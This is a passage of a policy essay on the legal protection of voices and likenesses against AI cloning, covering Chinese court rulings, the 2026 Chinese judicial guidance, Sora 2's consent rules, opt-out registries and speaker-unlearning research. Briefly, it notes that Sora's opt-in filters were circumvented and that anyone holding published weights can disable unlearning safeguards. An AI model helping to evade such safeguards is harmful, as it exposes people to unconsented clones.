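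A personality right leaves the final say with the person it protects. On the prevailing German view, Lehmann can license his voice but can't sell the right itself. In the Dietrich case, the Federal Court of Justice let heirs enforce the commercial part of the right, and in 2006 it limited that protection to ten years after death. A licensee has less security than a buyer of the right would, so he may pay less.

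The personality right is the better form for most people whose recordings are online, because they have no market for their voices and want the clone removed. Professional performers have more to gain from a right they can trade, but they also face the most pressure to give it up. Denmark could reduce that pressure by letting performers license imitations for uses described in the contract while forbidding outright transfers, much as California and New York restrict vague contracts on digital replicas.

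The 50-year term is harder to justify when it applies to ordinary people. Grieving relatives have a strong interest in stopping clones of someone who has just died, but few people in 2080 will remember the voice of a man who died in 2030. A shorter term would protect relatives nearly as well and give historians more freedom.

### Training, and other EU countries

Neither the Berlin ruling nor the Danish draft restricts training a base model. The draft's Section 73a covers only making an imitation available to the public, so the fan who clones the host's voice to hear the weather at home would not violate it. Someone who shared a speech model fitted to her voice could argue that he had published a tool rather than an imitation, and the draft, unlike Tennessee's ELVIS Act, has no rule on such tools. But anyone who published a clone could not use her open posting of the episodes as a defence,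 because she would have to consent to the imitation itself.

Other EU countries agree with Denmark's aim more than with its method. Every member state except Hungary signed a declaration that citizens need protection against digital replicas made without consent. Denmark's culture minister at the time said that Ireland intended to follow Denmark's rules, and Dutch officials have drafted their own bill. But several governments told Denmark that the problem goes beyond copyright.

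France and Italy have used criminal law instead. The French offence covers AI-generated content showing a person's image or words without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labeled as such. A labeled clone of the host reading an advertisement would fall outside that offence. The Danish draft has no exception for labeled content, so it would make the same clip illegal without her consent.

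## The Beijing voice-actor judgment and Chinese law on published personal data

China already has the kind of right that Denmark is still debating. Its Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects a person's voice under the same rules as a portrait, and a Beijing court applied those rules to a synthetic voice in April 2024, sixteen months before the Berlin judgment. Chinese judges have since received guidance on whether a developer may train a model on personal information that people have made public, which the Berlin court did not have to consider.

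### From an audiobook to an app

A voice actor whom the court calls only Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company. In May 2023 she found that numerous audiobooks online were using her voice without her consent, as Global Times' *Court rules on China's first AI voice rights case* (2024) reported. She traced the voice to Magic Sound Workshop, an app that reads text aloud. It had reached the app in four steps:

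1. The media company gave Yin's audio to a software company, under an agreement that let the software company use, copy and modify it for any purpose, commercial or not.
2. The software company built a text-to-speech product from just one of her recordings and sold it on another firm's cloud platform.
3. A reseller ordered the product for the app's operator.
4. The operator connected the product to its app without altering the voice.

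Yin sued all five companies. According to ciplawyer.cn's *China's first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld*, the app's operator argued that it had bought the voice legally from the software company, the software company said the audio came from the media company, and the media company said it owned the copyright in the recordings.

The Beijing Internet Court, which specializes in online disputes, rejected that defence on April 23, 2024. Copyright in the recordings did not include a right to let others use Yin's voice for AI, so the media company could not give the software company that permission. Similarly, Article 1019 of the Civil Code bars a photographer who owns the copyright in a portrait from publishing it without the sitter's consent, and Article 1023 extends the rules on portraits to voices. A Chinese judge would presumably treat a Creative Commons license the same way,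 so the Emilia user who wanted one speaker's voice for a YouTube channel would need that speaker's permission, whatever license the uploader had chosen.

Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan, according to a case summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The court ordered the media company and the software company to jointly pay her 250,000 yuan, about $34,500. The app's operator owed no damages, because it had paid a reasonable price and had reason to believe that the voice was authorized. The operator and the software company also had to apologize to Yin, and nobody appealed.

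A customer who innocently buys a cloned voice is therefore better off in Beijing than in Berlin, where the YouTuber owed Lehmann a license fee even though he had paid for his software. The Chinese rule is fairer to the customer, but it leaves the speaker to collect from whoever made the clone, who may be the hardest party to find.

### Who has to recognize the voice

The Beijing Internet Court explains its test in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight of its AI cases. A voice is recognizable if someone who has heard it repeatedly, or over a long period, can tell who is speaking. The law protects a person against a synthetic voice if the general public, or the public in the relevant field, can connect it with that person by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. In court, the judges compared the product's voice with Yin's and found them highly consistent.

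This is more generous than *Midler*, which protects only widely known voices. An audience of regular listeners should be enough, so the podcast host would probably qualify with a few thousand. The man whose only public recording is a wedding speech is less certain to qualify, although the same court has accepted a very small audience in a case about a picture. In that case, a member of a photographers' chat group had used AI to turn another member's profile photograph into a revealing cartoon. The court found that he had infringed her right to her likeness because the other members could tell who it was.

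In May 2025, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, included Yin's case in a list of typical cases marking the Civil Code's fifth anniversary. Typical cases are not binding, but the designation signals to lower courts that they should decide similar disputes the same way (National Law Review, *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical*, 2025).

### The "Meng Shuai" judgment

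In December 2024 a court in Chengdu dismissed a claim that looked much like Yin's. According to the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, a professional voice actor believed that "Meng Shuai," a voice in an app called Super Voice, was a copy of his own. He submitted four voiceprint reports with similarity scores between 88% and 95%, and the company submitted two with scores of 65% and 63%.

| | Yin (Beijing) | "Meng Shuai" (Chengdu) |
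|---|---|---|
| Source of the synthetic voice | One of Yin's recordings, which the software company had received from the media company | Disputed. The company said it had used open-source or authorized data. |
| Who has to recognize the speaker | The general public, or the public in the relevant field | The general public |
| What the judges relied on | A comparison in court | A comparison in court, giving no weight to the voiceprint reports |
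| Result | 250,000 yuan and two apologies | Claim dismissed, no appeal |

The two results are compatible. Yin's voice was the only one in the product, while the Chengdu actor never proved that his was in "Meng Shuai." If the company had really blended other people's voices and the result happened to resemble his, he should have lost. The Chengdu judges made a similar point, writing that he had to tolerate similarity "within reasonable limits," but they didn't define the limits.

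The courts disagree about the law. Marks & Clerk object that the Chengdu standard would leave voice actors who aren't celebrities with almost no protection, since their clients know their voices but the public doesn't. The objection is serious, and the Supreme People's Court's summary of Yin's case supports it, since there it is enough that "the public within a certain range" can identify the speaker.

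However, the Beijing judges may not have applied their own test very strictly. They found that ordinary people would connect the product with Yin, which is a lot to expect of people hearing an audiobook narrator. They probably reached this finding because the software company had used only her voice and the result sounded just like her. If so, a speaker needs to be famous only when they can't prove copying. The outcome then depends on evidence about training data, which only the company has, and the Chengdu court didn't order the company to disclose it.

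Marks & Clerk also criticize the court for disregarding the voiceprint reports, but that criticism is weaker. The two sides' experts compared the same voices and put their similarity at about 90% and about 64%. Such percentages mean little without a baseline for unrelated voices, which Greene's evidence against Google also lacked.

### Lectures and videos that anyone could watch

Yin's recordings reached the software company through a private agreement, so her case didn't test whether it matters that a recording was publicly posted. Two other cases in the Beijing court's collection come closer to that question. A collection chosen by the Beijing court carries less authority than one chosen by the Supreme People's Court, according to a later National Law Review note.

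In one case, a well-known speaker on education and parenting, surnamed Li, sued a company that sold books online. A livestream seller working for the company had taken video of Li's public talks and lessons, added a synthetic voice very close to Li's, and used the result to promote the books. The court found that this infringed Li's rights to likeness and voice, even though the talks were public. The livestream seller had posted the videos, but the company had to apologize and pay because it profited from them, could review them, and should have checked whether Li had agreed. If someone cut up the host's video episodes and used a clone of her to advertise a mattress, she would have a very similar claim.

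In the other case, Liao, who makes short videos in historical costume, sued an app that had turned some of the videos into templates where paying users could replace Liao's face with their own. The court held that this didn't infringe Liao's right to a likeness, since nobody could recognize Liao in the finished templates. Makeup, costume, lighting and camera work aren't part of a person in the way a face is.

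But Liao won on personal data. To replace the face, the software had to collect the original videos and blend Liao's features and expressions with those of the new face. The court held that this was processing Liao's personal information without consent, and ordered the company to apologize and pay for emotional distress. The case is a clear example of a court protecting someone whose recordings were free for followers to watch but were used in a way no viewer could detect. The company argued that the videos came from a lawful source and that another firm had supplied the face-swapping technology, but apparently not that the videos were public.

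### Training on information that is already public

That argument would have brought in a rule in China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which lets a company process information without consent if people have published it themselves or it is otherwise lawfully public. The company must keep the processing within a reasonable scope, stop if the person expressly refuses, and get consent if it would significantly affect the person's rights. The rule is broader than the European exception for data made public, which covers only what people publish about themselves. A guest's answers on a show would count as lawfully public in China even though the host uploaded them.

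The generative AI measures that took effect in August 2023 add little to this. They require providers to use training data from lawful sources and to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a university group that only does research.

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court published 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, with an explanation, in the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). Article 6 applies the rule on public information to training. Judges should generally find no infringement if a developer trains on lawfully public information within a reasonable scope and the person hasn't expressly refused. To decide what is reasonable, they consider:

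- whether the processing is necessary and appropriate for what the model does
- the type of information, how sensitive it is, and how its use might affect the person
- the setting in which the person published it, and the uses that person could reasonably have expected

The last factor is close to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. In a note accompanying the guidance, the court says, for example, that a platform may exceed the reasonable scope if it trains AI on users' posts after promising not to.

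The court's reason for the rule is practical. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) says that AI depends on large-scale training data, which inevitably contains lawfully public information. That explains why a developer can't ask everyone for permission, but it doesn't show that people lose nothing when they aren't asked.

Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the guidance creates no new law but carries considerable practical authority over how judges apply existing law. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship* (2026) reports that the drafters consulted local courts, government departments, industry and scholars, but not the general public. They left out the question of whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, because they couldn't agree. A developer could therefore satisfy Article 6 and still lose a copyright case over the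 same podcast.

Article 6 seems to favor permitting training on the host's episodes. She published them herself on a feed she wants people to use, and a base model needs speech like hers. The law applies to anyone whose information a company or university processes in mainland China, so it could cover the Shenzhen group that built Emilia even if she has never been to China.

Her right to refuse is the main protection left to her, and it is weak. Article 6 doesn't specify how to refuse, so it is unclear whether a sentence in her show notes would count. It also doesn't specify what a developer must do if she refuses after training. Most importantly, she has to know that someone is collecting her episodes. Wang (2026) supports open use of public data in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, but accepts that people can hardly control it in practice and proposes that developers disclose their training data.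 Without a duty to disclose, the right to refuse will mostly benefit people who already follow AI closely.

A bystander whose voice is caught in a recording may be able to argue that nobody lawfully published it. Chinese law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent, so a developer would take a considerable risk by keeping the clips that Emilia2's software labels as children's voices.

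### Whether a voice is sensitive information

Biometric data are also sensitive. A company that processes them needs a specific purpose, a sufficient need, strict safeguards and "separate consent," meaning consent to that particular processing rather than general agreement to terms of service. If every voice recording were biometric data, Article 6 would be of little use to anyone training a speech model.

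*最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子* (2026), by the Chinese intellectual property lawyer You Yunting, sets out two readings of the law. On the strict reading, faces and voices are biometric information, so training on them always requires separate consent. On the looser reading, whether separate consent is required depends on the use. An ordinary holiday photograph isn't sensitive until someone uses it to identify the person in it, as a face-scanning payment system does, or to degrade her.

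You believes the Supreme People's Court prefers the looser reading but can't openly adopt it because the statute is too clear. In its note, the court accepts that face data are biometric, then tells judges to assess the risk case by case and respect the person's real wishes. You expects developers to respond by continuing to keep their training data secret.

The looser reading makes more sense for base models. A speech model can train on the host's episodes without anybody finding out who she is, much as Wandtke argues under European law. That is less clearly true of the speaker embeddings that developers compute while preparing the data, which are close to voiceprints. A developer who kept them to find her in other recordings would need her separate consent on either reading.

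You doubts that the difference between learning faces in general and learning one person's face matters much inside a company. As evidence, he cites a leading Chinese video generator that produced Hollywood stars on request when it launched and blocked them a day later, after film studios protested. The block applied to the output, so the model could presumably still generate the stars' faces. This is a good reason not to trust a developer's account of its purpose, but it does little to support requiring consent for training on voices, since keeping the host out of the training data wouldn't prevent a clone of her.

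### Consent for clones and digital humans

Chinese law is much clearer that cloning requires consent. Since January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis," the official term for AI-generated media, have required services that edit faces or voices to remind users to tell the person concerned and to get that person's separate consent. The service doesn't have to check whether the user did so.

Under Article 4 of the 2026 guidance, someone who uses AI to make a recognizable digital likeness of another person, and then uses or publishes it without consent, infringes that person's rights. So does someone who uses a person's voice as "training material" and generates recognizable speech that imitates it. The voice rule doesn't require publication, so read literally, it would cover the fan who clones the host's voice to hear the weather at home. New York's publicity law and the Danish bill would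 not.

The words "training material" could also cause the opposite problem by being too narrow. They fit the software company that built a product from Yin's audiobook, but they fit current systems less well, because a model that copies a voice from a short clip doesn't train on the clip. A defendant could argue that he only gave the model a sample. Judges should reject that argument, because the Civil Code's protection of voices doesn't depend on the technique, and the court in Li's case found infringement because of how the voice sounded.

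The guidance leaves room for exceptions in other laws. Article 1020 of the Civil Code allows people to use a likeness as far as necessary for personal study, art appreciation, classroom teaching or scientific research, but only if its owner has already made it public. If judges extend this exception to voices, a project like VIPBench could rely on it, and perhaps the fan could too. News reporting has its own exception, but Article 1020 doesn't mention satire. A clone that makes false statements and lowers someone's reputation also infringes the right to reputation under Article 4. A Chinese parodist would therefore have less to rely on than a Danish one.

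Chinese courts have also dealt with AI characters that simulate a relationship with a real person, rather than just cloning the person's voice. A bookkeeping app let users create AI "companions," and many chose a celebrity surnamed He, uploading his pictures and picking a relationship with him, such as boyfriend or brother. Some also supplied material that taught the character how to talk. The company sorted this material and recommended the character to other users. The Beijing Internet Court held that the company had infringed the celebrity's rights to his name, likeness and dignity. It refused to treat the company as a neutral host for users' uploads because the app's design had encouraged users to build the character.

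More specific rules may follow. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on "digital virtual humans," partly in response to such infringements, according to CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). Providers would need separate consent before using sensitive information to model a person, and would have to delete that person's information if she withdrew consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. China Daily (2026) describes this as a requirement to get explicit consent before using anyone's likeness or voice to create a digital human.

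The right to withdraw would be the largest change. A podcaster who licensed a digital double to her network could later withdraw, which Lehrman and Sage could not easily do under an ordinary contract. The consultation closed on May 6, and the regulator doesn't seem to have issued a final version. Separate measures on AI services that interact like humans have applied since July 15, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

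### How people enforce these rules

A speaker who finds a clone of herself can sue for damages and an apology. Under the 2026 guidance, she has to prove by default that the defendant was at fault. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that has infringed someone's data rights must pay for the harm unless it proves that it was not at fault. Adding a data claim, as Liao did, would therefore help her, though she would still have to show that the company used her recordings. According to Zhao, the guidance lets judges in copyright cases require developers to produce evidence about their training data. If judges had applied that approach in Chengdu, the "Meng Shuai" actor might have learned whether the model was trained on his voice.

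Lawsuits are slow, so the guidance also confirms that judges can issue urgent injunctions. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) gives the example of a person whose altered face appears in false sexual claims and who could ask a court to act before the damage becomes hard to repair.

A notice to the provider will usually be quicker. If an AI service generates content that infringes someone's personality rights, she can notify the provider, giving her real identity and some initial evidence. The provider becomes liable if it doesn't promptly take measures such as stopping the output. Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) reports that Si Yanli, a senior official at the court, defended this rule by saying that providers can't foresee what users will type or review every result. That reasoning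 fits a general tool better than a catalogue of ready-made voices, because a company that builds and sells one actor's voice, as the software company did with Yin's, knows whose voice it is offering.

Users who deliberately prompt a system to produce infringing content are themselves liable. If a fake celebrity endorsement amounts to fraud, consumers can claim punitive damages, but the person imitated doesn't receive that money. Since September 2025, China has required labels on AI-generated content, but a label doesn't replace consent under Article 4.

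All of these remedies require someone to sue or notify. If a stranger downloads a model's weights and clones the host on his own computer, no provider can stop the output, and the host has to find him before she can sue him.

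## Sora 2 and opt-out registries

Lawsuits and notices come after somebody has made a clone. A company that runs a generator can decide beforehand whom it will imitate, but then it needs a default for the many people who haven't stated a preference. OpenAI chose three different defaults for Sora 2, which made ten-second videos with sound from written descriptions. It released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app for sharing the videos.

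### Three defaults at launch

Sora 2 required living people to opt in before they could appear in videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a block on videos of real people, except users who had enrolled through a feature called "cameo." To enroll, users filmed themselves from several angles and recorded themselves speaking, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) explains. They then chose who could put them in videos. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that users could revoke that permission at any time, and see and delete every video they appeared in, including other people's drafts.

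Sora 2 allowed copyrighted characters in its videos unless their owners opted out. OpenAI began telling studios and talent agencies about this only about a week before the launch, according to *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (Babu, 2025). Sora 2 also allowed videos of dead public figures.

These rules applied only to the model's output. The system card lists publicly available internet material among Sora 2's training data and describes no way for the people in it to opt out. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* suggests this may be because blocking certain characters in the output is easier than removing them from the training data afterwards. OpenAI had opposed opt-out rules for training, citing "significant implementation challenges."

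The launch rules protected the podcast host fairly well, at least on paper. Users couldn't upload videos or realistic photographs of people, so a fan couldn't give Sora her portrait, and she didn't have to do anything to prevent it.

### Complaints, new rules and closure

The opt-out default for characters lasted only days. In *Sora update #1*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness," and a share of the revenue. He warned that some videos would get through that shouldn't.

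Users also made many videos of dead public figures, including Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair and Michael Jackson doing standup comedy, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. George Carlin's daughter said she got emails about AI videos of him every day. OpenAI responded that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that representatives of the "recently deceased", a term it didn't define, could ask it to block depictions of them.

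Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police forced OpenAI to make a larger concession. On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would block his likeness. Fortune (2025) reported that representatives of other historical figures could now make the same request, and the joint statement no longer limited this option to people who had recently died.

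The opt-in rule for living people also sometimes failed. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, found that users had made videos of him although he had never opted in. This led to a joint statement on October 20 in which OpenAI agreed to work on the problem with talent agencies and SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union (TheWrap, *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*). MPR News (2025) reported the statement as a response to studios as well as performers.

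OpenAI tested Sora 2's safeguards with thousands of hostile prompts. Its system card gives block rates for six categories, including 95.1% for violence and 98.4% for sexual content that used someone's likeness. None of the six rates measured how often Sora would show a real person without their consent.

In March 2026, OpenAI loosened the rule for living people. Users could now turn photographs of friends and family into video if they attested that the people shown had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The fan could therefore have used the host's portrait by lying about consent, though only for a short time. The next day OpenAI said it would shut Sora down because the product used too much computing power and the company wanted to narrow its focus (Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026)). VentureBeat relayed a report that Disney's agreement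 to license its characters for Sora was off too. The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24 as the date when outside developers would lose access.

Another company may revive Sora. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* first reported this in October 2026, and *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, gives the details. OpenAI is negotiating with a start-up that makes video tools for filmmakers, founded by the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former head Bill Peebles and the investor Sujay Jaswa. They haven't settled whether the start-up will get the model's weights.

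OpenAI kept its promises to Cranston and the King estate through filters around the model and a list of people to block. A new owner of the weights would have a model trained on the same material, and to protect the people who complained it would need to build its own filters and get the list from OpenAI. OpenAI has also said it will permanently delete data associated with people's use of Sora. That is good for the privacy of users who recorded cameos, but it presumably leaves none of that data to pass on to a new owner.

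### Who decides for the dead

Dead people can't enroll or object, so someone else has to do it for them. In California, heirs hold the right to a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death, and a 2024 law, AB 1836, restricts digital replicas of dead performers. Germany limits the commercial right to 10 years, and Denmark's bill proposes 50.

OpenAI's free-speech argument has some merit. Nobody needs permission to write a play about King, and his estate has long charged for the use of his "I Have a Dream" speech. If heirs could veto every realistic depiction, they would have some control over how people tell history. The grocery-store videos are poor examples of the speech this argument protects, but the same veto would also apply to a careful documentary.

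Zelda Williams objected to people sending her clips of her father a decade after his death. Her complaint wasn't about property, and a licensing fee wouldn't have helped. Grief of that kind is a good reason for an opt-in rule that covers recent deaths and then lapses. The heirs of someone who died last year are usually easy to find, while tracing those of someone who died in 1940 may take a researcher weeks, and there may be nobody left to upset.

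An opt-out for estates mainly helps the famous. If the host died, her husband would have to find out that clones of her existed, identify the service that made them, and prove that he represented her estate.

### What a registry has to do

An opt-out registry has to enroll people and verify their identities, since otherwise an impostor could get a politician's real speeches removed. It then has to compare uploads or training files with the list. Finally, someone has to act on a match by removing a video, leaving a file out of training, or refusing to generate a voice.

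The best-known registry for training data covers images. In 2022 Spawning, a company founded by artists, opened a site called Have I Been Trained? where people could search LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures, and mark the ones they wanted left out. Stability AI promised to respect these choices when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. Mostly because art and stock-photo platforms registered works in bulk, the registry covered some 80 million by the spring of 2023, equal to about 1.4% of LAION-5B. Marking a link does not exclude copies of the same picture at other addresses. OpenAI announced a similar tool, Media Manager, in May 2024 and promised it by 2025, but missed the date.

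YouTube's likeness detection, which opened to members of its partner program in October 2025, scans uploaded videos. A creator submits a government ID and a short video of her face, and YouTube then shows her any videos that seem to include her face. She decides whether to request removal, and YouTube decides whether to grant it. At launch, the tool couldn't detect videos that copied only a voice, and it also returned genuine clips of the creator. Creators outside the partner program couldn't use it, and it covers only YouTube.

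The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. AI developers say this kind of automated analysis includes training. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable, and many publishers rely on robots.txt. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations. A central registry was still only a proposal in 2025.

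The host could opt the episodes on her own site out of data mining, but that wouldn't cover a fan's copy elsewhere. Her guests couldn't opt out, because that right belongs to the copyright owner. Research organizations may mine works for science even if she opts out, so her opt-out wouldn't stop a European university from building a dataset like Emilia.

Spawning and the EU rule attach an objection to a file or its address, which is easy to check but also easy to evade by copying the file. YouTube attaches the objection to a person's likeness, so it applies to every copy, but software has to recognize the person.

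### Ten false matches for every upload

Recognition gets harder as the list grows. Suppose 100,000 people have enrolled their voices, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. That is a strict setting, considering that the best models in VIPBench had equal error rates just under 2%. A platform compares each upload with everyone on the list, so the expected number of false matches per upload is

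$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 10$$

If the comparisons were independent, the chance that an innocent upload matched nobody would be about 1 in 20,000.

Almost all flags would be wrong. Say one upload in 1,000 contains a clone of an enrolled person and the software catches 90% of those. Then 1,000 uploads would produce, on average, 0.9 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. With a false-match rate a thousand times lower, one in 10 million, there would be ten false flags, and about one flag in twelve would be right. Human reviewers could sort through those flags, if the software still caught 90% of the clones at that setting.

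Platforms can also reduce false matches by first testing whether clips are synthetic and then checking for a match only among those flagged. If that test wrongly flagged 1% of genuine speech, false matches on genuine uploads would fall from ten to 0.1 on average. Or they can wait for a complaint. When the host reports a clip as an imitation of her, the software makes one comparison, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match.

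Neither method helps a developer who wants to remove enrolled speakers from training data, because the recordings are genuine and nobody has complained about any particular one. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the developer would throw away nearly every clip. At one in 10 million, the developer would lose about 1%, or some 2,300 of Emilia2's 229,000 hours, and could easily tolerate that. Wrongly deleting a clip from a dataset also hurts people much less than wrongly taking down their video.

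### When the enrolled voices sound alike

Professional voice actors have the most reason to enroll, but they may be the hardest people to tell apart. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested this in July on 1,168 Japanese voice actors, using about 63 hours of recordings, mostly demo clips from talent agencies' websites. Kato cut the recordings into segments of three to four seconds, computed speaker embeddings with eight models, and checked how often a segment's closest match belonged to a different actor.

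One widely used model trained on English speech got 13.3% of segments wrong. Combining four models and applying the best statistical corrections cut the error rate to 2.6%. But many of these comparisons paired segments of the same recording, which makes the software look more accurate than it is. When the matching segment had to come from a different recording, the corrected combination was wrong 13.0% of the time.

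Kato then cloned some of the actors' voices and compared the clones with a list of about 1,100. The threshold for a match was the point where the rates of false matches and missed matches were equal on real speech. The table compares the English model with one trained on Japanese voice actors.

| Test | English model | Voice-actor model |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of a listed actor scores above the threshold for that actor | 68% | 82% |
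| Clone of a listed actor points to a different actor | 19% | 1.5% |
| Clone of someone not on the list points to a listed actor | 54% | 14% |
| Invented voice, based on no recording, points to a listed actor | 17% | 12% |

The first three rows concern one cloning system, Seed-VC. Results for another, Irodori-TTS, were mostly worse.

A stricter threshold leads to fewer wrong accusations, but more clones of victims' voices go undetected. With the English model, Kato could reduce wrong accusations from 19% to 0.3%, but the share of clones the model recognized then fell from 68% to 14%. The voice-actor model recognized 57% of clones with no wrong accusations.

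Among the 458 actors whose agencies listed a gender, the English model also misidentified 24.5% of female actors' segments and 6.3% of male actors'. The gap disappeared with the voice-actor model, so at least part of the unfairness came from a poor choice of software.

Kato's list is about a hundredth the size of the one in the arithmetic above. Each Seed-VC clone matched an average of 0.20 innocent actors above the threshold with the voice-actor model and 3.7 with the English one. If those rates held for 100,000 people, a single clone would match about 18 innocent people with the voice-actor model and more than 300 with the English one. Ordinary voices are probably easier to tell apart than trained ones, so a general registry might produce fewer false matches. But Kato made the clones from some of the same audio used to enroll the actors, which makes them easier to recognize than a stranger's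 clones would be.

Kato concludes that such software can flag clips for people to check but shouldn't trigger takedowns by itself. People can also misjudge voices. In an experiment Kato cites, 798 regular viewers of an online performer compared pairs of clips, and 56% accepted a different person's voice as the performer's. The experiment covered only one performer, with one trial per condition, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to rely on fans as a check.

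This research also used public recordings. Kato relied on an exception for information analysis in Japanese copyright law, kept the audio and the clones private, and acknowledged that the exception doesn't cover publicity or personality rights. Voice actors in Japan have campaigned against unauthorized generative AI since 2024, and at least some of them would presumably have liked to be asked, even for a study meant to protect them.

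### Making a model forget a speaker

An opt-out is harder to honor after training. A developer can delete a person's files from a dataset in seconds, but the files' influence is already spread across the model's parameters and can't be removed by deleting one part of the model. Retraining without the files would remove it, but that would take a full training run for every batch of requests, and it wouldn't stop anyone from cloning the person's voice or face from a sample.

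Researchers have therefore started working on a different goal, a model that refuses to imitate particular people even when someone gives it a sample. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) was the first paper to define the problem for systems that clone from a short clip. It divides speakers into a set *F* to forget and a set *R* to retain. Given a clip $x_s$ of speaker *s* and a text *y*, the altered model $M'$ should produce

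$$M'(x_s, y) = \begin{cases} y \text{ in the voice of } s & \text{if } s \in R \\ y \text{ in some other voice} & \text{if } s \in F \end{cases}$$

The other voice also has to vary. If the model always disguised the host by raising her pitch, a user could lower it again and recover her voice. The solution uses the original model as a teacher. Without a clip, the original reads a text in a more or less random voice, and the altered model is trained to do the same whenever the clip is of somebody in *F*.

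This takes further training whenever the list changes. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) avoids that with a method called TruS, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and steers its internal activations away from the unwanted voice while it generates speech. The researchers tested TruS on F5-TTS, an open cloning model, measuring the output's similarity to the opted-out speaker and its intelligibility. Similarity fell noticeably, including for speakers the method hadn't seen before, and a test on emotional speech suggested that the method preserved the emotion in the sample.

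These results are encouraging for a company that runs its own service. They help little when the weights are published, because anyone who downloads the model can leave TruS switched off or use a copy from before the unlearning. The measurements also come from speaker embeddings, and Kato found that clones can score below the threshold for the right person even when the software clearly still captures who they are. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. Listening tests with people who know the speaker would be better evidence.

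The registry's matching problem also applies here. To refuse to imitate the host, the system has to recognize her in a user's clip, and it may mistakenly stop a similar-sounding woman from cloning her own voice.

### A voiceprint as the price of protection

YouTube asks people for an ID and an image of their face, and Sora asked people to record their face and voice before they could control their likeness in the app. A voice registry would need a voice sample from every member. The people who most dislike companies measuring their voices would have to let one do so to join, and a leak would expose verified names along with voice samples that could be used to identify each person in other recordings.

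The host would lose little privacy by enrolling, since her voice is already on an open feed under her name. The man whose only public recording is a wedding speech would lose much more, because nobody has yet linked his name to a voiceprint.

Opt-out registries also affect people who never enroll. To check every upload against the registry, a platform has to compute a voice embedding for each speaker, which closely resembles collecting a voiceprint under Illinois law and processing biometric data to identify someone under Article 9 of the GDPR. The platform could need consent from millions of uploaders and their guests to protect the few people who registered.

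Objections attached to files avoid these problems. If the host adds a line to her podcast feed refusing AI training, she doesn't have to provide biometric data, and software can read the line without misidentifying her voice. The line wouldn't cover copies on other sites or her appearances on other people's shows.

### Opt-out or opt-in

The main objection to opt-out is that it puts the work on the people whose likenesses are used. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the *University of Miami Law Review*'s website, criticizes OpenAI for leaving individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse and ask for its removal. Cranston had help from a union and an agency, but the host has neither and would have to fill in another form for every new generator.

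Many people will never learn that an opt-out registry exists. If 29% of speakers would opt out, as in the Twitter survey, but only one in twenty knows about the registry, about 1.5% will enroll. A developer who treats everyone else as willing would then be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

Opt-in has the opposite problem, because it leaves out people who would have agreed but were never reached. If a developer's request reached one person in twenty and 53% of them agreed, the share in the same survey, the developer would get under 3% of the material, or around 6,000 of Emilia2's hours. In He and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on about that much speech cloned voices somewhat less closely than models trained on far more, so English speech synthesis would still work, at lower quality. For a language with a few hundred hours online, opt-in by email could leave almost nothing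 unless someone paid people to record.

Some companies are trying opt-in. In October 2024, SAG-AFTRA signed an agreement with Ethovox, which is building a base model for voice under the union's AI rules. Unions make opt-in easier because one negotiation can reach thousands of speakers, but it reaches only professionals, and a model trained on actors will probably sound like actors.

The argument for opt-in is much stronger when a model clones one person, because there is only one person to ask. Sora also showed that plenty of people will volunteer when they keep control. For example, Jake Paul, a boxer and influencer, let the public make videos of him. OpenAI's trouble with living people came from enforcing its opt-in rule badly, and an opt-out rule would have left Cranston worse off.

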